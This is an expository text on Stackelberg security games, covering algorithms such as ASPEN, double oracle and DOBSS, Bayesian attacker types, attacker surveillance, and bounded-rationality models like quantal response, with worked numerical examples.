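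Both proofs work for zero-sum games, so the difficulty doesn't come from the players' differing values. Giving up commitment wouldn't help either, because commitment makes no difference in zero-sum games.

Simple counting can fail even when the problem is easy to solve. In one example, six targets form two separate triangles, and three identical guards can each cover any two corners of one triangle. The guards can cover at most five targets at once, although by simple counting, using each of the six sides half the time would cover all six. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time because, once each target has a weight, a fast matching algorithm can find the assignment that covers the greatest total weight. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use this algorithm as a subroutine to solve the full linear programme without listing its variables.

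### Adding assignments only when they help

The same idea helps in the NP-hard cases, although it is not guaranteed to be fast. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, by Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, gives an example with 10 marshals, 100 flights and tours of three flights each. There can be up to 100,000 tours, and roughly 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose ten of them. No computer can store all these combinations, but an optimal mixture needs only a tiny fraction of them.

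Their algorithm, ASPEN, uses column generation, a technique that adds columns (here, joint assignments) to a linear programme as it needs them. For a given guess about which target the attacker will choose, it works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of joint assignments.
2. Find the defender's best mixture of those assignments.
3. Use the solution to calculate how much additional cover at each target would help her.
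4. Search all legal assignments, including unlisted ones, for the one that would help most.
5. If it would improve the mixture, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The third step relies on dual variables, which measure how much the best achievable payoff would change if a constraint were slightly looser. ASPEN combines them into a cost $\hat c_t$ for covering each target t, which is negative where cover is useful. The reduced cost of assignment j is then

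$$\bar c_j=\sum_t \hat c_t P_{jt}-h$$

where $P_{jt}$ is 1 if the assignment covers t and 0 otherwise, and h is the dual variable for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The search looks for the lowest reduced cost. If even that is not negative, no missing assignment can improve the solution, and the current mixture is optimal for the guessed target.

The restricted four-target game illustrates the savings, since the defender needs only three of the four assignments. With just the assignment that misses target 3, she gets −3. When she adds the one that misses target 4, her best mixture makes targets 3 and 4 equally attractive to the attacker and raises her payoff to −1.83. Adding the assignment that misses target 2 raises it to 0.

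ASPEN treats the search in step 4 as a network flow problem. Each tour is a path through a network, and each marshal is one unit of flow along a path. An additional constraint prevents two marshals from being assigned to the same flight. This search is the computationally hard step. If it could always be done in polynomial time, so could the whole problem, which Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr proved is NP-hard.

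To decide which target to guess first, ASPEN solves a relaxed version of the game that ignores most of the scheduling constraints, using a variant of the levelling procedure. This gives an upper limit on the defender's payoff for each possible target. ASPEN starts with the target that has the highest limit and stops once it finds a solution that meets all the constraints and has a payoff at least as high as the limit for every remaining target.

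The algorithm it replaced worked with coverage probabilities and could be badly wrong about longer tours. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues give an example with five flights in a ring, where each tour covers two neighbouring flights and no flight may carry two marshals. The defender has three marshals but can use only two, so she covers four flights on any day and each flight at most 80% of the time. The older method gave a figure of 100%. With the example's payoffs, it would have put her payoff at 1, when the best she can do is −0.2.

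### When the attacker's list is also too long

A terrorist who drives through a city chooses a route as well as a target. Sinha and colleagues put the number of attacker strategies in a road network problem at around 10¹⁸, so listing them all is as infeasible as listing all the defender's strategies.

The double oracle method first solves a small game in which each player has only a few strategies. One subroutine, or oracle, then searches all the defender's strategies for her best response to the attacker's current mixed strategy, and a second does the same for the attacker. The method adds any improvement to that player's strategies in the small game and solves it again. If neither player can improve, each is already playing a best response from all their available strategies, so the solution is also an equilibrium of the full game.

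Suppose four targets are worth 10, 4, 2 and 1 in a zero-sum game, and one guard can fully protect any one of them. The defender's and attacker's lists of options both begin with only the most valuable target. The attacker gets nothing there because it is guarded, so his oracle adds the target worth 4. He now attacks that one, so the defender's oracle adds it too. In the resulting two-by-two game, she guards the more valuable target with probability 5/7 and the attacker expects 20/7, or about 2.86. The other two targets are worth less than that even with no guard, so the method stops without adding them.

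Jain, An and Tambe's *Security Games Applied to Real-World* describes RUGGED, a double oracle algorithm for placing police checkpoints on roads. It found optimal plans for up to four checkpoints in a real city network of 250 nodes within 10 hours. Both oracles have to solve NP-hard problems, and the method assumes a zero-sum game. Four checkpoints is a small number for a city, and Jain, An and Tambe accept that larger deployments would need a better algorithm.

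Abstraction is a cruder approach: merge similar options, solve the smaller game and translate the solution back to the original game. Researchers have used it extensively in poker. The resulting strategy can be worse, because a rational attacker will look for differences between options that the merging hid. If the defender in the original, unrestricted four-target game treats targets 2 and 3 as two copies of an average target, she gives each of them coverage of 0.42. The attacker then goes to target 3, the more valuable of the two, and the defender's payoff falls from −0.5 to −1.73.

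Airport passenger screening has produced some of the largest games, with more than 10³³ pure strategies for the defender, according to Sinha and colleagues. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) model a screener who sorts passengers by risk level and flight and sends each category through different combinations of equipment. To avoid listing the pure strategies, they work with the average number of passengers from each category sent through each combination. However, some of these averages do not correspond to any mixture of assignments of whole passengers.

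Brown and colleagues proved that this difficulty disappears exactly when the constraints can be divided into two families so that, for any two constraints in the same family, either they involve separate quantities or one contains the other. Equipment limits usually violate this condition. A passenger screened by both an X-ray machine and a metal detector uses capacity on both, so the two limits overlap without either containing the other.

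Their remedy is to split one machine's capacity in advance, reserving part of it for passengers who also use the other machine. The condition then holds and the screener can carry out the plan, but a poor split can rule out the best plan, so the method guarantees an optimal answer only in certain cases. In experiments, it still ran faster than column generation and found better solutions.

### Several types of attacker

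An airport may face a lone bomber or an organised group, and they may not want the same things. A Bayesian Stackelberg game represents this with several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and a known probability of appearing. The defender doesn't know which type she faces, so she commits to one mixed strategy against all of them, and whichever type appears plays its best response to that strategy.

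Jain, An and Tambe give an example with two targets. Each cell lists the payoff when the target is covered, then the payoff when it isn't.

| | Target 1: defender | Target 1: attacker | Target 2: defender | Target 2: attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 10, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, −10 | −1, 1 |
| **Type B** | 5, −4 | −2, 1 | 4, −5 | −1, 2 |

Suppose the types are equally likely and the defender has one guard, whom she posts at target 1 with probability c. Type A is willing to attack target 1 if c is at most 1/2, and type B if c is at most 1/3. If she knew the attacker's type, the defender would choose c = 1/2 against type A, for a payoff of 5, and c = 1/3 against type B, for a payoff of 1.

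She can find the best compromise by checking each pair of replies. If both types attack target 1, her average payoff is at most 1.17. If A attacks target 1 and B attacks target 2, she can get an average of 2.25 by choosing c = 1/2. If both attack target 2, she gets at most −2.75. The remaining pair, in which A attacks target 2 and B attacks target 1, is impossible, because A attacks target 2 only if c is at least 1/2, and B does not attack target 1 when c is that high. She therefore chooses c = 1/2, which gives her 5 against A and −0.5 against B.

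The standard conversion, named after the economist John Harsanyi, replaces the attacker types with a single attacker whose plan specifies what each type will do. Conitzer and Sandholm's method then applies, with these plans as the attacker's possible replies. With Q targets and L types there are $Q^L$ plans, each needing its own linear programme. Jain, Pita and colleagues report in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security* that the Los Angeles airport problem had 784 defender actions and up to four attacker types with eight actions each. With four types, the conversion would produce 8⁴ = 4,096 linear programmes.

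Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, replaced them with one mixed-integer programme. Their method, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), was the algorithm behind ARMOR. It keeps a separate payoff table for each type. Let $x_i$ be the probability of the defender's pure strategy i, and let $q^l_j$ be 1 if type l chooses action j and 0 otherwise. Each type chooses exactly one action. If type l appears with probability $p^l$, and $R^l_{ij}$ and $C^l_{ij}$ are the defender's and attacker's payoffs, the problem is

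$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i\sum_l\sum_j p^l R^l_{ij}\,x_i\,q^l_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\ 0\le a^l-\sum_i C^l_{ij}\,x_i\le(1-q^l_j)M\ \ \text{for every type } l \text{ and action } j$$

$a^l$ is the best payoff available to type l, and M is a very large number. The left inequality ensures that no action gives a payoff above $a^l$. For the chosen action, the right side is zero, so its payoff must equal $a^l$. For every other action, M makes the right side so large that the right inequality always holds. This pair of inequalities therefore replaces a separate linear programme for every possible reply.

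The objective still multiplies two unknowns, which a linear programme cannot do. DOBSS replaces each product $x_i q^l_j$ with a new variable $z^l_{ij}$. Since each type chooses one action, the new variables for that action equal the defender's probabilities and all the others are zero. Linear constraints can enforce this. They also require

$$\sum_j z^l_{ij}=\sum_j z^1_{ij}$$

for every type l and defender strategy i, so that she uses the same mixture whichever type she faces.

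At the airport's size, this gives one programme with 32 yes-or-no variables and about 25,000 continuous ones. Jain, Pita and colleagues report a solving time of about 80 seconds. In the worst case the solver still has to examine all 4,096 combinations of replies, but it can usually discard large groups at once by showing that even the best member of a group would be worse than a solution it has already found.

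Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the Bayesian problem is NP-hard, and reformulating it doesn't change that. It is also hard to approximate, because the solution quality that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee gets worse as the number of types grows. Multiple types are much easier to handle in zero-sum games, where each type's best response is whatever is worst for the defender. An ordinary linear programme can represent that response without yes-or-no variables, and Brown and colleagues use this in their screening model.

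Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a guard visits two houses and a robber chooses one to rob. With two houses and 14 types of robber, the older method of solving separate linear programmes took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within the 30-minute limit, while DOBSS solved all the cases up to 14 types within 400 seconds. Running time still grew exponentially, and with seven houses almost every case with more than eight types exceeded the limit.

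Later algorithms reduce the number of combinations before the main search. HBGS, which Jain, An and Tambe describe, divides the types into small groups and solves a game for each. In the two-type example, A can't attack target 2 while B attacks target 1, and adding more types would not make that possible. When HBGS solves a larger game, it can therefore skip every plan that contains this pair of attacks. A related algorithm, HBSA, combines this pruning with column generation for games that have both several attacker types and too many defender assignments to list.

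Jain, An and Tambe also looked at which games take longest to solve, comparing eight algorithms across models of airport checkpoints, air marshals and port patrols. In all three settings, games took longest to solve when the defender had about half the resources she could usefully deploy.

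## Whether the attacker observes the defence

Every calculation so far assumes that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. But watching the defender delays the attack, may get him caught and may not reveal undercover guards. If he strikes without watching, the defender's commitment can't influence him, and the two sides are in effect playing a simultaneous game.

Whether the attacker observes the defence can change what the defender should do. In the row-and-column game at the start, committing to an even mixture of a and b earned the row player 2.5. If the column player can't see the mixture, he plays c, and she gets 0.5 instead of the 1 she would have got by playing a. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, in a large class of security games, an agency that doesn't know whether anyone is watching doesn't have to choose between a strategy for attackers who observe it and another for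 attackers who don't.

### Why one strategy can serve for both games

The levelling procedure gives the defender a minimax strategy, meaning one that makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible with the guards available. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if the attacker strikes only one target, the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies are exactly the minimax strategies, even when the game is not zero-sum.

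The proof builds a zero-sum game by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. Let $\Delta_d(t)$ be the amount that cover at target t gains the defender if he attacks there, and $\Delta_a(t)$ the amount it costs him. If he attacks t with probability $a_t$, extra cover there is worth $a_t\Delta_d(t)$ per unit to her. In the zero-sum game, it is worth $\Delta_a(t)$ times his probability of attacking t. The proof therefore changes his probabilities to

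$$\bar a_t=\lambda\,a_t\,\frac{\Delta_d(t)}{\Delta_a(t)}$$

where λ makes them add up to 1. The defender now ranks her strategies in the same order in both games. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both, and he chooses among the same targets, so he is still playing a best response. Every equilibrium of one game therefore matches an equilibrium of the other with the same defender strategy, and in zero-sum games the Nash strategies are the minimax strategies.

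It follows that Nash equilibria in these games are interchangeable, meaning that if the defender plays a strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker plays a strategy from another, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. This is not true of the two drivers on a narrow road. The attacker also gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, although the defender may not.

The last step is to show that the best commitment is also a minimax strategy. Suppose it left the attacker with more than the minimum. The defender could switch to a minimax strategy, then reduce cover at the targets he favoured under the original commitment until he favoured them again, but with a payoff only slightly above the minimum. Each of those targets would still have more cover than it had originally, so the defender would be better off, and the original commitment can't have been the best.

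The trimming works only if the defender can remove cover from one target without changing the cover on the others. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore require that every subset of a schedule is itself a schedule. For example, a guard who can cover targets 1 and 2 together must also be able to cover either one alone, or neither. Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy.

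### The four-target example again

The standard four-target game meets the condition because each guard covers a single target, so the levelled coverage of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 should be a Nash strategy. To confirm this, we need an attacker's mixture that gives the defender no reason to move a guard.

Covering a target gains the defender 1 at targets 1 and 2, 3 at target 3 and 8 at target 4 if that target is attacked. She has no reason to move a guard if the attacker's probabilities are inversely proportional to these gains, at 24/59, 24/59, 8/59 and 3/59. Every target is worth 0 to the attacker, so he also has no reason to change. Korzhyk and colleagues' uniqueness theorems also apply here, so this is the only Nash equilibrium.

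The defender's expected payoff, however, is

$$\frac{24(-0.5)+24(-1.67)+8(-1.5)+3(-4.67)}{59}\approx-1.32$$

compared with −0.5 in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The coverage is the same, but the attacker no longer breaks ties in her favour. An agency can therefore use the Stackelberg coverage without knowing whether he watches, but it shouldn't rely on the Stackelberg payoff.

The theorem also assumes that an attacker who hasn't watched will play his equilibrium mixture, which he can work out only if he knows the defender's payoffs. If he instead attacks the most valuable target, she gets −4.67. She can protect herself against this by posting one guard permanently at target 4 and levelling the other three targets with the second guard, with coverage of 0.29, 0.26 and 0.45. This lowers her payoff against a fully informed attacker only slightly, from −0.5 to −0.71, and her expected payoff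 is never worse than −2, wherever he strikes.

### When the two strategies differ

Airport checkpoints and port patrols meet the subset condition, but air marshals don't, because they must fly complete tours. In principle, a marshal could leave one leg uncovered by travelling as an ordinary passenger. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that she would have to commit to doing nothing if someone hijacked that flight, and the attacker would have to believe that she would do nothing.

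They give an example with one guard, who covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Payoff (covered, uncovered) | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 |
| **Attacker** | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If he is watching, she covers the first pair only half the time, which makes targets 1 and 2 equally attractive to him, and she gets 9.5. The guard spends the other half of the time on targets that nobody will attack, only to keep target 1 attractive. If he isn't watching, this achieves nothing, and in the only Nash equilibrium she always covers the first pair, he attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

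To estimate how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. They computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game, then used a linear programme to look for a mixed strategy for the attacker that would form a Nash equilibrium with it. When the attacker struck one target and schedules contained two or three, the search failed in fewer than 6% of games. The failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. These results are encouraging for air marshals, who have many possible tours, most with two flights, though real flight networks are not random.

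When the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in many more games, even when each guard covered a single target. One example has one guard and two simultaneous attacks.

| Payoff (covered, uncovered) | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | −10, −11 | 0, −3 | 0, −3 |
| **Attacker** | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

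An attack on target 1 does the defender great damage, which a guard there hardly reduces. The guard is useful mainly as a deterrent, and she can deter the attacker only if he knows about her. If he observes the defence, the best coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. He then attacks targets 2 and 3, and the defender gets −5. If he doesn't observe it, the only equilibrium leaves target 1 unguarded and splits the guard's time between targets 2 and 3. He always attacks target 1 and one of the other two, and the defender gets −12.5.

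The defender loses much more by wrongly assuming that the attacker isn't watching than by wrongly assuming that he is. If she uses the Stackelberg coverage against an attacker who isn't watching and plays his equilibrium mixture, she gets −12.83, only 0.33 less than she could have had. If she uses the Nash coverage and he is watching, she gets −12.5 when she could have had −5. Provided he plays that same mixture whenever he isn't watching, the Stackelberg coverage is better as long as the chance that he is watching exceeds about 4%.

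Korzhyk and colleagues propose a game in which the defender chooses her probabilities and the attacker then observes them with some known probability. If her Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy whatever the chance of observation. Otherwise, her equilibrium strategy may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy.

In general two-player games, finding the best commitment is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, but multiple attacks can reverse this. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), a paper on quantum computing that draws on security games, notes that when an attacker strikes several targets and the payoffs are summed, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr could compute a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, but finding the best commitment was NP-hard. Their algorithm starts with no guards and adds them gradually, tracking both sides' best responses. Clanin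 and Bhattacharya later sorted the possible equilibria into seven types, which gave them a more intuitive method.

For games with a single attack, *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) shows that the defender's best and worst Nash equilibria can be found in polynomial time exactly when her best-response problem can be solved that quickly. In ordinary two-player games, finding a player's best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard.

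### Strikes one after another

An attacker may also strike several targets in sequence, which gives the defender time to react. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models a city as a network of targets over which both sides fly drones. Each attacking drone has a limited battery, and its payload limits how many times it can strike. It follows a path chosen in advance and can't see a defending drone until they meet, at which point the defending drone destroys it. The defender learns an attacking drone's position once it has struck, and can then redirect her own drones.

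There are far too many possible plans to list. Mutzari and colleagues' algorithm, S2D2, divides the city into neighbourhoods and solves a game between one attacking and one defending drone in each. It then uses the results to decide how to distribute the defending drones. In tests on maps of 80 cities, S2D2 did better for the defender than greedy methods based on earlier work. Mutzari and colleagues proved that it comes close to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the city's layout satisfies certain conditions, which real cities may not meet.

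The attacker in this model still knows the defender's mixed strategy. This is less plausible here than at an airport, where an attacker can watch the routine for months, because the drones are launched only when an attack is imminent. Some earlier work on sequential attacks avoided the issue by assuming a zero-sum game, in which Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide. Mutzari and colleagues let the two sides value targets differently, so the attacker's knowledge may matter.

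### Attackers who watch for a few days

Most real attackers probably know something about the defence without knowing its exact probabilities. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, imagine one who drives around the entrances of Los Angeles airport for 20 days, notes where the checkpoints are, and strikes a week later. He begins with a prior belief about the defender's strategy and updates it after each day. In the simplest version, he starts out as if he had already seen every possible assignment once. If there are N assignments and he sees assignment A on $o_A$ of τ days, he estimates its probability as

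$$\frac{o_A+1}{N+\tau}$$

In the four-target game, there are six ways to place two guards, and each target is guarded in three of them. Before watching, the attacker therefore thinks each target has a guard half the time, and he prefers target 4. Suppose the defender uses the levelled coverage, and he watches for 24 days on which the guards' frequencies match it exactly. He sees a guard at target 4 on 16 days and estimates its coverage as 19/30, or 63%, slightly below the true 67%. He expects 0.5 from attacking target 4 and no more than 0 elsewhere, so he attacks it. This is the attack the defender least wants, and she gets −4.67.

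In their experiments, An and colleagues found that the best defence against brief surveillance gives the most valuable targets more cover than the Stackelberg strategy does. They also measured how much the defender loses by planning for a perfectly informed attacker, using random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. The average loss was 49.3 when the attacker had watched for one day and 26.2 when he had watched for ten. Overestimating how long the attacker watched usually led to a smaller loss than underestimating it. The defender lost 21.3 by planning for ten days of surveillance when the attacker watched for one, and 41.0 by planning for one day when he watched for ten.

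These losses depend heavily on what the attacker believed beforehand. By default, the experiments gave his prior belief the weight of 55 days of observation, so ten days of watching hardly changed it. The experiments also assumed that the defender knew this prior belief, which a real agency would struggle to discover.

Watching the defender for longer doesn't always help the attacker, even in a zero-sum game. In an example by An and colleagues, a single guard can protect one of two targets each day, and the targets are worth 1 and 0.99. An attacker who watches for one day attacks whichever target had no guard, and the defender's expected loss is about 0.50. An attacker who watches for two days may see the guard once at each target. If so, he thinks they are equally protected and attacks the more valuable one. Knowing this, the defender can guard that target more often and reduce her expected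 loss to about 0.47.

An attacker can also decide day by day whether to keep watching. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, by An, Brown and colleagues, assigns a fixed cost to each observation and proves an upper limit on how many the attacker will make. The limit exists because each new day changes his estimate of the defender's strategy less than the last, while the cost stays the same. In the four-target game, with the same starting belief and a cost of 0.5 a day, he never watches for more than 24 days. In simulations with 20 random games per setting, planning for this attacker gave the defender a higher payoff than assuming that the attacker had perfect knowledge or made a fixed number of observations.

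Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, ask when such refinements are unnecessary. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg strategy guarantees the defender the value of the game, so an attacker's mistakes can only help her. By ignoring his limited surveillance, she gives up only the chance to exploit it. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, she has m resources that cover at most d targets each, and he makes k observations, their proof shows that this costs her at most

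$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk+1)}{k}}+\frac{2}{mdk+1}$$

The formula doesn't depend on the number of targets, so the guarantee is useful when a few guards protect a huge network, but it is weak when surveillance is short. With one guard who covers one target at a time, the limit is 0.88 after 20 observations and 0.17 after 1,000.

The guarantee fails when the game isn't zero-sum. Blum and colleagues describe two targets that an attacker values equally but the defender doesn't. An attack on the first gives the defender 1 if her only guard is there and 0 if not, while an attack on the second gives her 0 or −1. If she divides the guard's time equally, chance variation in what the attacker observes decides where he strikes, and she averages 0. If she guards the first target slightly less than half the time, she can steer an attacker who watches for long enough towards it and average almost ½. Blum and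 colleagues consider the zero-sum assumption mild because the systems for coast guard patrols and fare inspection used it, but the airport and air marshal games were not zero-sum.

All these attackers learn how often guards are in each place. An attacker who can also see where the guards are on the day, as in the leaks that Xu and colleagues studied, poses a different problem.

### Several attackers, none of whom watches

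A defender may not know who will attack or whether the attacker will have observed the defence. If no type of attacker observes it, the natural solution is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which the defender and every type of attacker play best responses, given the probability of each type. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find such an equilibrium in simple security games, a question he first posed in 2015.

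The conversion to a zero-sum game, which made the single-attacker case manageable, doesn't carry over directly. Each attacker type needs its own scaling factor λ, and these factors change the weight each type should have in the zero-sum game. The factors depend on where each type attacks, so the defender would need to know the equilibrium before she could write down the game used to find it.

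## Attackers who do not choose the exact best response

An attacker who knows the defender's exact probabilities may still not attack the target the model predicts. He may overlook a small difference between two targets, misjudge a risk or choose badly. In the four-target game, he can depart from the prediction without making a mistake, because the levelled coverage makes all four targets equally good for him. The defender, however, gets −0.5 if he attacks target 1 and −4.67 if he attacks target 4.

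### When the defender can break the tie

The usual remedy is to reduce the cover at target 1 very slightly, so that the attacker strictly prefers that target. Sinha and colleagues consider this possible in most cases. It works here because the defender can reduce cover at one target without reducing it elsewhere.

*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2019) shows that scheduling constraints can make such an adjustment impossible. In one example, a single guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

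| Payoff (covered, uncovered) | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 1, −1 | 100, 0 | 2, −2 | 30, −3 |
| **Attacker** | −1, 1 | −2, 2 | −3, 3 | −8, 4 |

If the guard covers the first three targets with probability x, they are worth 1 − 2x, 2(1 − 2x) and 3(1 − 2x) to the attacker. He prefers target 3 to target 2 when x is below ½, and target 1 to target 2 when x is above ½. He is willing to attack target 2 only when x is exactly ½ and all three are worth 0. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium uses x = ½ and gives the defender 50, assuming he attacks target 2. If she moves x even slightly away from ½, he attacks target 1 or target 3 instead, and she gets about 0. She can do better than that by setting x just above 9/14, which makes target 4 strictly best for him and gives her about 8.8.

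Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some defender strategy makes it the attacker's only best response. Their alternative solution, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, gives the defender the highest payoff she can secure, to within an arbitrarily small amount, even if the attacker breaks ties against her. She first solves one linear programme per target to check whether it is inducible, then finds her best commitment among those that lead him to attack an inducible target. If two targets are always worth the same to him, she treats them as one and assumes he attacks the one that is worse for her. In their tests, this took almost no longer than finding the usual equilibrium.

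If every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, as at airport checkpoints, the usual equilibrium is also inducible, provided that the target the attacker chooses has some cover. It may not be inducible for air marshals, who can't skip a flight in the middle of a tour. In random games with 100 targets and one guard, only 15% to 30% of the targets were inducible. Guo and colleagues warn that an agency relying on the usual equilibrium's inflated payoff might buy too few resources, or the wrong kind.

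### Why optimal mixtures tend to be unstable

Bulinski and colleagues proved that optimal mixtures in other Stackelberg games are also almost always unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that hurts the leader.

The proof divides the leader's possible mixtures into regions according to which reply is best for the follower. Within a region, her payoff changes linearly with her probabilities, so it is highest at a corner. If that corner isn't a pure strategy, it lies on the border with another region, where the follower has two best responses. Her payoffs from those two replies could be equal only by coincidence. In the row-and-column game, the border is at p = ½, where she gets 2.5 if he plays d and 0.5 if he plays c.

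The gap is also unlikely to be tiny. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly distributed between −W and W, the probability that her best commitment is mixed and has a gap of at most g is no more than a constant times g/W, where the constant depends only on the number of strategies.

This does not make randomising a mistake. Von Stengel and Zamir's earlier work implies that, in almost all games, the leader can get as close as she likes to the optimal payoff by choosing a mixture near the optimal one, as long as the follower always plays an exact best response.

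Zero-sum games are always stable, but they don't contradict the theorem, because independently drawn payoffs for the two players have zero probability of producing one. Security games are also a special case, because "almost all" refers to payoff tables in which every entry can vary separately. In a security game, many entries must be equal because only the attacked target matters, so a mixed optimum can be stable. Under the defender's best plan for the restricted four-target game, which mixes three joint assignments, target 1 is worth −1 to the attacker and no other target is worth more than −1.2, so a slight misjudgement wouldn't change his choice.

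### Attackers who choose better targets more often

Quantal response replaces the single best response with a probability for every target. If the attacker expects $U_a(t)$ from target t, he attacks it with probability

$$q_t=\frac{e^{\lambda U_a(t)}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_a(s)}}$$

The parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. At λ = 0 he chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows his choice approaches a best response. If one target is worth one point more than another, he is $e^\lambda$ times as likely to choose it. Doubling every payoff therefore has the same effect as doubling λ, so the meaning of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed this model for games in 1995, and the US Coast Guard's patrol scheduler later used it.

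Under the levelled coverage, all four targets are worth 0 to the attacker, so he attacks each with probability ¼ whatever λ is. The defender's expected payoff is −2.08 instead of −0.5. Reducing cover at target 1 to 0.49 hardly changes this when λ = 1, because a payoff gain of 0.02 barely affects the attacker's choice.

If she makes a larger change, moving 2/15 of a guard from target 1 to target 4, the cover at target 4 rises to 0.80 and its value to the attacker falls to −2. With λ = 1, he then attacks it only 4% of the time, and her payoff improves a great deal, to about −1.30. A perfectly rational attacker would choose target 1, giving her −0.63, so the added protection lowers her payoff against him by only 0.13.

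Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, derive a formula for what favourable tie-breaking hides. As λ grows, a quantal attacker still splits his attacks evenly among the tied targets, so the equilibrium overstates the defender's payoff by

$$\max_{t\in T}U_d(t)-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}U_d(t)$$

where T is the set of tied targets. In the four-target game, the difference is 1.58. To steer such an attacker away from the other targets, she has to create a payoff difference of the order of 1/λ, which may require a substantial change in coverage.

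A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment against a quantal attacker. It needs no tie-breaking rule, because the attacker's probabilities change smoothly with the defender's. A more rational attacker, meaning one with a higher λ, isn't always more dangerous. In a game about placing decoys on an eight-node computer network, Rahman and colleagues found that the defender's best payoff was −47.3 at λ = 0.1, fell to −51.2 at λ = 0.5, and then rose towards −48.9 as λ became very large.

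Quantal response assumes that the attacker's errors are random but that he correctly weighs each payoff by its probability. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the randomness but replaced $\lambda U_a(t)$ with a subjective utility, a simple weighted sum:

$$\hat U_a(t)=w_1c_t+w_2U_a^u(t)+w_3U_a^c(t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the coverage probability, and the other two terms are the attacker's payoffs when the target is uncovered (the reward) and covered (the penalty). People who judge targets this way add up the three weighted terms instead of multiplying payoffs by probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. With these weights, raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points deters people about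 as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points.

If the defender uses the levelled coverage in the four-target game, the weights predict that people will attack target 2 about 45% of the time, because it has the least cover. They will attack target 4 about 28% of the time and target 1, the target the equilibrium predicts, only 9%. The defender's expected payoff is −2.36. The weights come from a game with eight targets, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show how an attacker can have clear preferences among targets with equal expected payoffs.

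*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) also tests anchoring theory, in which people perceive probabilities as closer to equal than they are, and prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. Anchoring could hurt the defender in the four-target game. If the attacker perceives each coverage probability as halfway between its true value and ½, he thinks target 4 is covered with probability 0.58 instead of 0.67. He then expects a payoff of 1.25 there and no more than 0 elsewhere, so he attacks target 4.

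### Limiting the damage without predicting the attacker

A defender with little data about attackers may prefer not to estimate λ or any weights. She can instead choose the coverage that limits the damage if the attacker makes a small mistake.

A defender can prepare for such an attacker by guarding against every reply that is nearly best for him. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, took this approach with an algorithm called COBRA. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, later defined a version that always has a solution. In this version, the defender considers every reply that gives the attacker a payoff less than δ below his best. She assumes he will choose the one that is worst for her, and picks the commitment that gives her the highest payoff under that assumption.

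In the four-target game with δ = 0.5, the defender makes target 1 worth 0.5 more to the attacker than each of the others. She does this by covering the four targets with probabilities 0.40, 0.38, 0.54 and 0.69, which gives her a payoff of −0.60. She gives up only 0.10 to be safe from any mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by less than 0.5.

Gan and colleagues proved a general limit on this loss. Let D be the largest margin such that, for every reply, the leader has some strategy that makes it the follower's best by at least that margin. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than D, robustness reduces her payoff by at most δ/D. To see why, suppose she plays her ordinary equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − δ/D, and otherwise plays the strategy that makes the follower's equilibrium reply best by at least D. That reply is then best by at least δ, and she loses at most δ/D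 because she departs from her equilibrium strategy only with that probability.

Gan and colleagues proved that in general games, even getting within 1/(2n) of the optimal payoff is NP-hard, where n is the number of possible replies. But the four-target case is easy because levelling still works, with an extra margin for target 1.

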